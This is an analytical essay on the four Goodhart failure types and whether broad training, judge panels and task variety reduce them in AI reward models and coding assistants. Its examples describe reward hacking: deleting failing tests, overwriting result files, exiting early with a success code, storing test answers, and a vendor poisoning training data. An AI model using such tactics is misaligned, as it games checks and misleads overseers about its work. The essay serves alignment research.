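# Which Goodhart failures broad training reduces: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial

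## The four failures and what broad training means

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, warning that a pattern found in past statistics will usually break down once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes". Most people know a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and its fame to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Citation counts, for example, are informative about a scientist's work until scientists start writing papers to collect citations.

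Goodhart's law matters for AI because developers build AI systems by optimising scores. They also train each system on varied material, which may discourage tricks that raise the score on one task but fail on the next. Broad training could also reinforce a trick, if it fools a scorer used on every task. Which of these happens depends on the kind of Goodhart failure. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment theorist, distinguished four kinds in a 2017 online post: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He and David Manheim defined them more precisely in a 2018 paper.

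### Goal, proxy and scorer

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant. Its goal is software that does what users asked for on every input they give it, and that a colleague can still repair next year. Nobody can measure this goal directly, so the company writes unit tests, which are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers, and trains the assistant to pass as many as possible. The pass rate is the proxy, the measured quantity that the company optimises in place of the goal. The test suite and the program that runs it are the scorer, meaning whatever produces the proxy value.

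Scorers come in other forms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists human annotations, labels from AI systems and automatic verifiers as the sources from which proxies are built. Unit tests are a kind of automatic verifier. Developers train a reward model on human preferences to score another model's outputs. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the whole problem as a property of the evaluator, its word for the scorer, and not of the agents being evaluated. This is useful because a perfect pass rate on ten tests is a different proxy from one on ten thousand, even though both have the same name.

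The trained assistant is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. Optimisation pressure is the amount of search for high proxy values, for example the number of candidate programs the company compares or training steps it runs.

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy value in a way that does not serve the goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term in almost the same way, as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A narrower, formal definition of reward hacking covers only cases where optimising the proxy makes true performance worse. The wider sense is more convenient here because some Goodhart failures only waste effort.

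### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from a set of possible states of a system. A function G gives the true value of each state, and a function M gives its proxy value. The designer, called the regulator in the paper, can see only M and accepts the states whose M is above some threshold. Raising that threshold is the simplest form of optimisation pressure.

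Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than this and a little noise:

M = G + noise

Suppose the company has the assistant write a thousand programs for one request and keeps the one with the highest pass rate on thirty test inputs. Some programs contain a bug that none of these inputs triggers, so their scores are too high. The top program is probably good but probably also lucky, so its true quality will on average fall short of its score. If goal and noise are independent, both follow a bell curve, and the goal has four times the variance of the noise, then a formula derived by Majka and El-Mhamdi implies that when the score exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal value is about 0.8m, a fifth below the threshold. The company should still pick the top program, because it has no better information. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects and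 say that no inexact metric can avoid it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection carries the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. It has two forms. In one, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the designer's model of the relation is roughly right where the designer checked it but too simple elsewhere. Suppose the company checked a few hundred programs written by its staff and found that higher pass rates go with better software. Complexity also harms software, but the staff all write fairly simple programs, so its effect hardly shows up in the data. Hard selection on the pass rate then favors programs with thousands of lines of special cases for odd inputs, where each special case passes one more test. The harm from complexity, which was too small to notice in the staff's programs, now outweighs the other effects. A statistician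 makes the same mistake by fitting a straight line to a short stretch of a curve and then extrapolating.

The other form is a change of regime. Here the relation itself differs on the far side of some boundary a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is too strong for the instrument. In the coding assistant's case, if three tests in a hundred contain mistakes and accept only a wrong answer, a correct program can score at most 97%. More passes mean better code up to that score, but any program that scores higher must give some of the wrong answers, typically because it contains stored answers to the tests. Even careful study of programs scoring below 97% would not have revealed that the relationship between passes and quality changes above that score.

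Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. If someone uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, the windmills themselves can slow the wind. Such an action can intervene in three places.

One place to intervene is a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Familiarity with a project's libraries raises both the pass rate and the real quality of the code, so the company trains the assistant until it is as familiar with them as it can be. The software improves, but every later version of the assistant now has the same familiarity. The remaining differences in pass rate come from other sources, so the pass rate has become a poorer guide to which version is best. Another place is an intermediary between the goal and the proxy. Good code runs through the tests and finishes with a status code for success, which the scorer reads.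 An assistant that adds a line to end the program early with that code gets full marks, whatever the quality of its work. The last place is the metric itself, as when the assistant deletes the failing tests or overwrites the results file. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing the grades.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by whether the designer has given that party an incentive. Without one, the second party can still exploit its knowledge of the metric. Suppose a vendor supplies part of the code on which the company trains its assistant, and would like the assistant to favour the vendor's own library. The vendor knows that the company will keep whichever version passes the most tests. So it puts its library into exactly those examples that do well for reasons unrelated to quality, such as tricks that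 fit the company's test format. The company selects for passes, thereby selects for tricks, and gets the library along with them. In symbols, the company's proxy is

M_R = G_R + X

where X is the part of the score that has nothing to do with quality, and the vendor selects on

M_A = G_A · X

which is its own goal multiplied by that same part. Across all states, M_A need not correlate with what the vendor wants at all. The correlation appears only among the states that the company's selection lets through.

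When the designer creates an incentive by adding the metric M_R to the agent's existing goal, the result is a cobra effect. The name comes from colonial India, where the British supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) notes that there is little historical evidence for the story, and Manheim and Garrabrant also hedge about it. In what they call the normal cobra effect, the agent changes some cause of the metric that the designer assumed was fixed, such as the contents of the test folder. In the non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among outputs. For example, the company expects one honest attempt per request, but the assistant writes two hundred drafts, runs the tests on each and hands in the one that scores best. The assistant hasn't tampered with anything, but it has selected on the proxy much harder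 than the company planned for, so the regressional and extremal errors grow.

### Selection, intervention and the second agent

The main distinction in Manheim and Garrabrant is between failures that need only selection (regressional and extremal) and those that need an intervention (causal) or another agent (adversarial). One can tell which side a problem falls on by imagining that the company only chooses among finished programs, with the tests locked away. Lucky programs and programs full of special cases still rank highest, but nobody can delete a test, and choosing alters neither the programs nor the tests.

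The essay *Selection vs Control* makes a related distinction between two kinds of optimiser. A selection process, such as a filter, accepts some items and rejects others, and its earlier choices don't affect the quality of later items. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, uses sensors and actuators to steer its only flight as it goes. Picking the best of a thousand programs is selection. An assistant that works for an hour in a company's file system, reading error messages and changing files, is much closer to control.

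Training an assistant of this kind involves both selection and intervention, because the training process selects among policies and each policy intervenes in an environment. A policy that deletes failing tests will therefore do well under selection, even though the training process never touches a test. This is why the causal and adversarial failures, which sound like problems for governments and their subjects, also occur in machine learning.

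It also makes causal and adversarial failures hard to separate. An assistant that deletes a test could fit either category. Manheim and Garrabrant's classification depends on who counts as the regulator: a teacher who changes grades commits metric manipulation, a causal failure, if the teacher runs the system, but produces a cobra effect, an adversarial one, if the teacher works under somebody else's incentives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, which its experiments were not expected to show because the models of the time were too weak. A workable convention is to call a failure causal when the policy has learned an action that changes the score while bypassing the goal, and adversarial when the policy (or an outsider) chooses its behaviour based on how the scorer works, to serve an aim of its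 own. A policy can learn the first kind of behaviour by trial and error, whereas the second requires some model of the scorer.

### Disputes over the taxonomy

Some people think that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* uses the example of choosing basketball players by height. Height predicts ability imperfectly, so the tallest candidate will rarely be the best player. But taller players are still better on average, even at the top of the range, so height remains a decent but imperfect measure when it is used for selection. On this view, the name should be kept for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. *All I know is Goodhart* similarly says that people who invoke the law usually mean that maximising the proxy does damage, as when a nail factory maximises straight pieces of metal and ends up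 producing more metal but fewer nails.

How well the mathematics supports this objection depends on the kind of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) takes the model M = G + noise, with noise independent of the goal, and examines how well M and G correlate among the candidates with the highest M. When both follow a bell curve, this correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If M and G correlate at 0.99 overall, the paper's rule of thumb allows the designer to select down to roughly the top candidate in 50 billion before worrying. If the noise instead has a heavy tail, so that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, the paper advises against selecting anything narrower than the top 14% at the same overall correlation. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the noise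 follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top candidates becomes negative, and selecting harder does harm.

Majka and El-Mhamdi name these outcomes. They call Goodhart's law benign when the correlation fades but the expected goal value keeps rising to its maximum, as happens with bell-curve noise when the goal varies more than the noise. The law is weak when the goal value stalls below its maximum, and strong when optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. So the critic is right only about well-behaved noise. Suppose a test runner has a rare bug that gives a huge score to any program that crashes it. Its scores still fit M = G + noise, but selection will find the crashing programs. That seems reason enough to keep the regressional category, provided one checks the tail of the noise each time.

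The boundary between regressional and causal Goodhart is also disputed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and a reward model has learned to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by the reward model's score then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal if the designer only selects answers. In their scheme, a designer who overlooks a shared cause but only selects gets a worse regressional error or an extremal one. Their usage is better for judging training methods because it distinguishes a scorer that relies on a misleading feature from a policy that interferes with the scoring.

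*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad and suggests splitting it by what went wrong with the incentive. The best-rewarded outcome may be the wrong one, or it may be the right one but the rewards along the way may lead the agent elsewhere. In one example of the second problem, an agent learning to cross a room found penalties everywhere and rewards out of reach, so it learned to walk out of bounds because that ended the episode. The agent may also corrupt the information that reaches the designer, like executives who inflate earnings reports to collect bonuses. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had always said this category was the least clear. He added that in his later work on systems with many agents, every such failure turned out to be one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right,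 "adversarial" differs from the other three labels in describing who exploits a weakness rather than what the weakness is. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model an adversarial case in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, where a predictor is trained on clean data and then applied to people who pay to alter the features it relies on. If the cost of an alteration grows with the square of its size, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the predictor's squared slopes.

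A more radical proposal, Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, attributes all Goodhart problems to a mistaken causal diagram. It classifies them by whether the mistake lies in which variables influence which, the form of the influence, or the distribution of the random parts. Causal Goodhart becomes an error of structure and extremal Goodhart an error of function. Regressional Goodhart becomes a direct path from the intervention to the measure that bypasses the target, and adversarial Goodhart becomes a case where the world has changed since the designer studied it. This scheme is tidy, but it treats every failure as a mistaken belief held by the designer. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal Goodhart can arise without any uncertainty or misunderstanding, although they also list missing knowledge and lack of foresight among its causes. Knowing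 which mechanism is at work is more useful for predicting the effect of a change in training than knowing which belief was false.

A reader of Garrabrant's original post objected that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data is a separate mistake and shouldn't count as Goodhart's law. Garrabrant agreed that a mismatch between training data and the world is not enough. It counts if the mismatch arises because somebody optimised the proxy to a large value. If an assistant that learned only Python writes poor code in an obscure language, that is an ordinary distribution shift. Extremal Goodhart occurs when training has pushed an assistant towards programs made of special cases. Much research on varied training concerns ordinary shifts, so it is only indirect evidence about Goodhart's law.

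### Four meanings of broad training

"Broad training" is at least as loose a term as "Goodhart". It can mean four things, which affect different parts of the problem.

Breadth of situations is variety in the inputs or environments in which a system trains on one task. The company might give its assistant repositories of every size and age, in twenty programming languages, and still score it by unit tests. This changes the policy but not the scoring rule. A trick that depends on a quirk of one repository adds little to the total score across thousands of them. The added situations help mainly if they include distinguishing cases, where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the goal lead to different results. Even these help only if they are scored correctly. If the tests in the new repositories reward stored answers, the assistant learns to store answers. Even when the scores are correct, a lack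 of distinguishing cases can produce goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended aim in new situations. By Garrabrant's criterion, goal misgeneralisation is related to Goodhart's law but is not an instance of it.

Breadth of tasks means variety in what the system has to do, such as writing code, proving theorems, booking flights and summarising contracts. Adding tasks changes the policy, but it changes the proxy only to the extent that the new tasks bring new scorers. Independent error, the part of a proxy's error that differs from task to task, tends to cancel when a policy has to do well on all the tasks together. Adding tasks does not remove shared error, which is the part the tasks have in common. If one reward model grades the summaries, the proofs and the explanations that accompany the code, it forms a shared measurement channel, and a flattering style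 that inflates its scores will do so in all three.

Breadth of judges is the number and independence of the scorers, and the variety of the data behind them. The company could commission test suites from several teams who never speak to one another, or add human reviewers. This changes the proxy directly, and changes the policy only because the policy now trains against a different proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal as a remedy for Goodhart's law, since averaging reduces variance. The hard part is making the scorers independent. If five teams all test only small inputs, they count as one judge for large inputs.

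Conduct training teaches a system to behave as intended, apart from succeeding at the task, and it is broad when it covers a variety of situations. The assistant might practise reporting a faulty test instead of working around it, then do the equivalent in spreadsheets, customer service and games. This training changes the policy but leaves the test suite as exploitable as before. Someone or something also has to judge whether the assistant behaved well, and that judgement is another proxy.

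All four usually come with more training, and therefore more optimisation pressure, which confuses the comparison. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target, and that designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will actually guide. The same applies to breadth. If a developer doubles both the number of tasks and the number of training steps, and reward hacking increases, the cause may be the extra tasks or simply the extra time the assistant had to find ways to hack the reward.

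## Theory of selection: errors that average out and errors beyond the training range

Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, so ordinary statistics can explain how breadth affects them. Broader training reduces regressional errors when the added judges or tasks have different errors, but it reduces extremal errors only if it includes data from the region the optimiser will reach.

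### Averaging several judges

Suppose the coding company commissions k test suites from k teams instead of relying on one. Suite i gives a program the score

M_i = G + e_i

where every error e_i has mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The company ranks programs by their mean score. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances, so k errors contribute k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by k and its variance by k²:

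Var(mean error) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

As the company adds suites, the independent error, (1 − ρ)/k, shrinks toward zero, but the shared error, ρ, stays the same.

Survey statisticians have used this formula for decades. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies it to panels of AI judges and derives an effective number of judges, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. At ρ = 0.3, sixteen judges are equivalent to 2.9 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.3.

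In an original calculation of the effect on selection, the goal and the errors follow bell curves, with goal variance 1 and σ² = 1. The mean score then has a correlation of 1/√(1 + v) with the goal, where v is the variance of the mean error. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. If the company keeps the top-scoring program out of 1,000, that program's expected goal value is therefore about 3.24 times the correlation.

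| Test suites | Error correlation ρ | Correlation with goal | Winner's expected goal value | Winner's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.71 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.97 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| unlimited | 0.3 | 0.88 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

A perfect scorer would get the company 3.24. Sixteen independent suites recover about 90% of what the company loses by relying on a single suite, and sixteen suites with ρ = 0.3 recover about half. Adding more suites of the same kind beyond sixteen adds almost nothing.

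*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" In this example, a designer who knows v can divide the winning score by 1 + v to get a fair estimate of the program's quality (4.6 becomes 2.3). This corrects the forecast but doesn't change which program wins. It also requires knowing ρ, the correlation between the suites' errors. If the errors of sixteen suites correlate at 0.3 but the designer believes they are independent, the designer will correct 3.8 to 3.5 instead of 2.8.

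Afrin and Shihab also limit how much damage a longer search can do. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the best-scoring of K candidates overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from a constant offset for each prompt. On average, it falls short of the best candidate by at most twice that amount. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises both limits by only 41%. With such errors, even mediocre breadth therefore offsets a great deal of extra search. By the same formula, a search scored by the sixteen suites with ρ = 0.3 could cover about 500 million candidates before its limit reached that of a thousand-candidate search scored by one suite.

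### Why a panel cannot detect its own shared error

A great deal therefore depends on ρ, but Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can find the shared error from the judges' scores alone. For example, the scores would be identical whether long answers really are better and every judge scores them correctly, or long answers are no better and every judge overrates them by the same amount.

This makes disagreement among judges a poor safety check, because among panels whose members are equally accurate individually, the one that agrees most is the least reliable. With equal variances, the average disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, and adding the variance of the mean error to it always gives σ². For five judges with σ² = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the disagreement from 0.8 to 0.08 and raises the variance of the mean error from 0.2 to 0.92.

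The designer therefore needs a standard from outside the panel, such as careful human review. If that standard is noisy, its noise appears in every judge's measured error and looks like error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two outside standards whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The covariance between the errors measured against one standard and those measured against the other then reflects only the judges' real errors.

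Their own audit of real models is small. In panels of four reward models, the effective number of judges was about 1.5, although noise in the held-out model used as the standard may have lowered this figure. They also had judges select among a small language model's answers to grade-school maths problems. A panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and no more sophisticated way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean. The language model solved only 3% of the problems it attempted, so the test left little room for large differences.

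### From judges to tasks

The company could also compare versions of its assistant on sixteen tasks, which take the place of the sixteen teams testing one program. If a version's general ability is G and its score on task i is G + e_i, the same formula and table apply. The correlation ρ now measures how much error the tasks have in common, for example because one reward model grades them all.

An original argument shows how this plays out in training, where scores from many tasks add up. Take one habit that the assistant might acquire, such as claiming at the end of every answer that it has double-checked its work. Suppose the habit is slightly harmful and costs 0.05 units of goal value per task. On task i the scorer overrates the habit by c + u_i, where c is the shared error and u_i is an independent error with standard deviation 1. Over k tasks, the habit changes the total score by

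k(c − 0.05) + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_k)

The shared error contributes kc, which grows in proportion to k. The independent errors partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of only √k.

If c is zero, the probability that the habit raises the score is 48% with one task, 31% with a hundred, and about 3 in 10 million with ten thousand, so broad training almost certainly removes the habit. If c is 0.1, the probabilities are instead 52%, 69% and nearly 100%. The habit is just as harmful as before, but the scorer overrates it by more than the harm it does, so adding tasks makes training more likely to keep it.

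This argument has an important limit, because it assumes that the assistant adopts the habit everywhere or nowhere. A capable assistant knows whether it is writing Python or booking a flight. Even when c is zero, it can use the habit only on those tasks where u_i is greater than 0.05. That is 48% of tasks, whether there are ten or ten million. In general, if a policy can choose its behaviour b_i separately for each task, then

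max Σ M_i(b_i) = Σ max M_i(b_i)

The policy gets the highest total by pushing every proxy as high as it will go, and nothing cancels.

The assistant has to discover and store each separate exploit, which is harder when a fixed number of training steps is spread over ten thousand tasks and each task gets few steps. A larger model and a longer training run both make it easier to learn separate exploits. How much averaging a developer gets from breadth of tasks therefore depends on how far the system carries its habits from one task to another, which can't be determined from statistics.

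### When one huge error is enough

Averaging works less well on heavy-tailed errors, such as those from the test runner's crash bug. Suppose each of k independent errors exceeds a large value x with probability Cx^(−a). The number a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. For the mean to exceed x, the sum must exceed kx. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, rely on a standard fact about such errors: when the sum of two is very large, the cause is most likely one extreme error rather than two fairly large ones. The same holds for k errors, so the chance that the sum exceeds kx is about k times the chance that a single error does. The rest is an original, if elementary, derivation:

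P(mean error > x) ≈ k · C(kx)^(−a) = k^(1−a) · Cx^(−a)

Averaging multiplies the tail probability by k^(1−a), which is less than 1 when a is greater than 1. The exponent −a doesn't change, so the tail stays just as heavy.

Suppose an error large enough to mislead the company occurs once in 30,000 programs. If the errors have a heavy tail with a = 3, averaging sixteen independent suites makes such an error 256 times rarer, or about once in 8 million. The company loses that whole benefit if it searches 256 times as many candidates. With a = 1.5, it loses the benefit by searching only four times as many. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, the same averaging would reduce the frequency to less than one in 10^57, which is effectively never. With a heavy tail, averaging independent suites therefore delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. If all sixteen suites run on the same faulty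 test runner, a crash inflates every score at once, so averaging doesn't delay the failure at all.

Part of the weakness comes from using the mean. If the company ranked programs by the median of fifteen independent suites, at least eight suites would have to make a huge error together for the median to be far off, which multiplies the tail exponent of its error by eight. The median suits a panel of judges scoring the same answer, but it is less natural in training across tasks, where the developer wants every task to count. It also doesn't help with shared errors, which move the median as easily as the mean.

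### The theorems and their assumptions

Several theorems describe what happens to the goal G as selection on the proxy M becomes ever stricter. They use the model M = G + error, but differ in the tails they assume and in whether the error depends on the goal.

| Goal | Error | Result of extreme selection | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve, possibly dependent on the goal, with smaller variance | Correlation fades, goal value keeps rising (benign) | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
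| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Correlation reaches zero, goal value stalls below its maximum (weak) | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Correlation turns negative, goal value falls back after rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Correlation approaches 1 | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Unbounded, finite mean | Tail lighter than exponential, independent | Goal value rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
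| Finite mean, tail much lighter than the error's | Heavy tail, independent | Goal value returns to its unselected average | Kwa and colleagues |
| Exponential | Power law, largest when the goal value is low | Goal value falls to its minimum (strong) | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

A weaker correlation among the top scorers is not alarming in itself. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* notes that correlations usually fall when one looks only at a narrow range of a variable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain how the correlation can become negative. Among programs that score at least m, a bad program needs a larger error to reach m than a good one does. If errors follow a power law, programs that need a larger error also tend to exceed m by a wider margin, so the worst programs in the group end up with the highest scores. If errors are exponential, the average margin is the same for every program, so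 the scores are uninformative. If errors follow a bell curve, the margin shrinks as the needed error grows, so the good programs still score higher.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect "strong" whenever the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates, even if the goal does not fall to its minimum. The effect with a uniform goal and power-law error is strong only in this sense, because extreme selection leaves the company no worse off than choosing a program at random.

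Kwa and colleagues apply the heavy-tailed case to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a language model to score highly with a reward model. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs, to limit how much it can exploit the reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a new policy matches the original except that, with a small probability c/t, it produces an output that the reward model overrates by more than t. The average reward rises by about c, however large t is. As t grows, the deviation becomes rarer, and the penalty shrinks towards zero because outputs with huge errors were not extremely rare under the original model. Some policies therefore have enormous rewards and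 almost no penalty, but no more real value than the original model. The proof does not establish that training will find these policies.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and a search for adversarial inputs. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. If tails are light and errors are independent of the goal, overoptimisation should not occur, yet other experiments have found it in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal.

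Their example of such dependence is also the best test of what averaging can do. Let the goal follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. When the goal value lies between −1 and 1, the scorer's error follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2, and otherwise the error is zero. No tail here is heavy. But a score of 8 is far more likely to come from a mediocre program with a large error than from a program whose true value is 8, so harder selection never gets the company beyond mediocre programs. (Kwa and colleagues put the limiting goal value at 0. Working through the integral gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, but the goal stalls either way.)

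An original extension of the example adds more judges. Averaging sixteen independent errors cuts the standard deviation within the band from 2 to 0.5. Excellent programs then have the heavier tail, so harder selection raises the goal value without limit. But if the errors correlate at 0.3, their average has a variance of 1.4, which is still more than the goal's variance of 1, and the goal value still stalls. Even an unlimited number of judges would only reduce the variance to 1.2. In the table of test suites, a correlation of 0.3 removed some of the benefit of breadth, but here it determines whether the proxy works at all under strong selection.

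Majka and El-Mhamdi treat dependence between bell curves more generally. If the goal has variance A, the error has variance B and their covariance is c, the expected goal value above a high threshold m approaches

m(A + c)/(A + B + 2c)

They assume that A is greater than B, which guarantees that A + c is positive. Without that assumption, harder selection can make the goal steadily worse, even without heavy tails. For example, the formula gives −0.25m when A = 1, B = 4 and c = −1.5. This could happen if the scorer's largest errors favoured a trait that harms the software, such as length. Adding judges whose errors are otherwise independent lowers B, but doesn't change the covariance if they all share this bias. A + c would have to be positive if B fell below A, but the shared bias keeps B from getting that small.

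In their heavy-tailed result, the error is largest when the goal value is low. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because large errors then come from even worse candidates. Tail thickness alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger when error and goal are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is thickest where the goal value is lowest. In that case, selection still drives the goal towards minus infinity.

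El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimates how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the best measured performance had a true value of 986, while the best available was 56,539. Under bell-curve assumptions, choosing by this measure should have captured about 80% of the possible gain.

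Capping the score is one defence against heavy tails. A pass rate is already capped, since no bug can push it above 100%. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can create a new error when the goal itself has a heavy tail. For example, if a trading system's measured profits and losses are capped, losses beyond the cap carry no extra penalty, even when they are ruinous. Capping also does not control how a program behaves once selection leaves the range in which the score was informative.

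### A straight line through a curve

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The next example, an original calculation, quantifies the form of extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency.

Suppose programs differ in how much code they devote to special cases. The true value of a program with x thousand lines of it is

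G(x) = x − 0.1x²

Special cases help at first and then make the program unmanageable. The value peaks at x = 5 and falls back to zero at x = 10. The company doesn't know this. It audits programs spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 2 and fits a straight line by least squares, which gives 0.07 + 0.8x. The line looks accurate because it is never off by more than 0.07 within the audited range. If the company uses it to score programs, it will select for more and more special cases, and a program at x = 10 will score about 8 even though it is worthless.

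If the company audits programs up to x = 6, beyond the peak, the best straight line becomes 0.6 + 0.4x. This line is flatter but still rises, so the company makes the same mistake even with more varied data. However, the line now misses by up to 0.6 within the audited range, nine times as much as before, so anybody who checks the fit can see the problem.

The solution is a scorer that can fit a curve. If the company fits a quadratic, the uncertainty in the estimated curvature is proportional to 1/L², where L is the width of the audited range, so tripling the range cuts the error ninefold. With 100 audits, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the narrow range gives a curvature of −0.1 ± 0.17. That estimate has a 28% chance of being positive, in which case the score again keeps rising as special cases are added. The wide range gives −0.1 ± 0.02 and puts the peak at 5 ± 0.4. The company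 would need 81 times as many audits to estimate the curvature as precisely from the narrow range.

Adding more judges is no substitute for this coverage. If sixteen teams each fit a straight line to their own 100 audits between 0 and 2, their predictions at x = 10 will scatter by about 0.8 around a common overestimate of 8. Averaging the predictions removes the scatter but not the overestimate. The teams' errors were mostly independent inside the audited range, so the correlation measured there is almost no guide to the correlation where the optimiser is heading. If the teams fit quadratic curves instead, their predictions at x = 10 scatter by about 14. This disagreement is a useful warning, because the error comes from thin data rather than from an assumption that all the teams share.

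The coverage has to be in the data used to fit the scorer, because training the assistant on more varied repositories does not change the scorer's straight-line fit.

### A boundary outside the data

Wider data helped in the example because the same curve held everywhere. Garrabrant's original post on the four failures contains an example in which it doesn't. Let proxy and goal follow correlated bell curves, but suppose that only combinations inside a disc of radius R are possible:

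proxy² + goal² < R²

As someone draws more points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value, the goal value at first rises too. But the point on the disc with the highest proxy value, R, has a goal value of 0. With enough draws, the selected point approaches it, and the correlation no longer matters because the disc's boundary determines which point is selected.

This original calculation assumes that both variables have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that R is 5. At a proxy value of 3, the typical goal value is 2.4 and the boundary allows up to 4, so the boundary is practically invisible in the data. The typical goal value meets the boundary when the proxy is about 3.9 and the goal about 3.1. At a proxy value of 4.9, the goal cannot exceed 1. A company with a million audits below a proxy value of 3 would know the slope almost perfectly but not know that pushing the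 proxy to 5 reduces the goal value to 0.

Breadth helps here only if it reaches the boundary. Random sampling reaches it very slowly, since points with a proxy above 4.9 are rarer than one in a trillion. A trained policy is more dangerous because each training step starts from the previous one, so the policy can move into a region that the designer's samples would practically never contain. Adding varied data from ordinary programs covers the middle of the disc more densely. But the company needs audits of the strange programs that strong optimisation produces, and it may not know what these look like until it has optimised.

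### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand when further optimisation will become harmful, so developers need to limit it, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. They start from the theorems above, according to which the outcome of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the difference between proxy and goal. To know that tail, developers would have to know the goal, but they use a proxy because nobody can write down the goal for a general-purpose AI system as a formula.

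The argument is convincing against claims of a guarantee. The disc supports it, since no amount of data from the middle reveals the edge, and judge scores alone cannot reveal shared error. A guarantee is also hard to obtain in practice. Afrin and Shihab derive a certificate that bounds the damage from a search of a given size, using outside standards and a score with a known range. When they applied it to real maths problems with 80 certification prompts, it was valid but uninformative in all 855 settings. They estimate that a useful certificate would have required about 100,000 pairs of answers.

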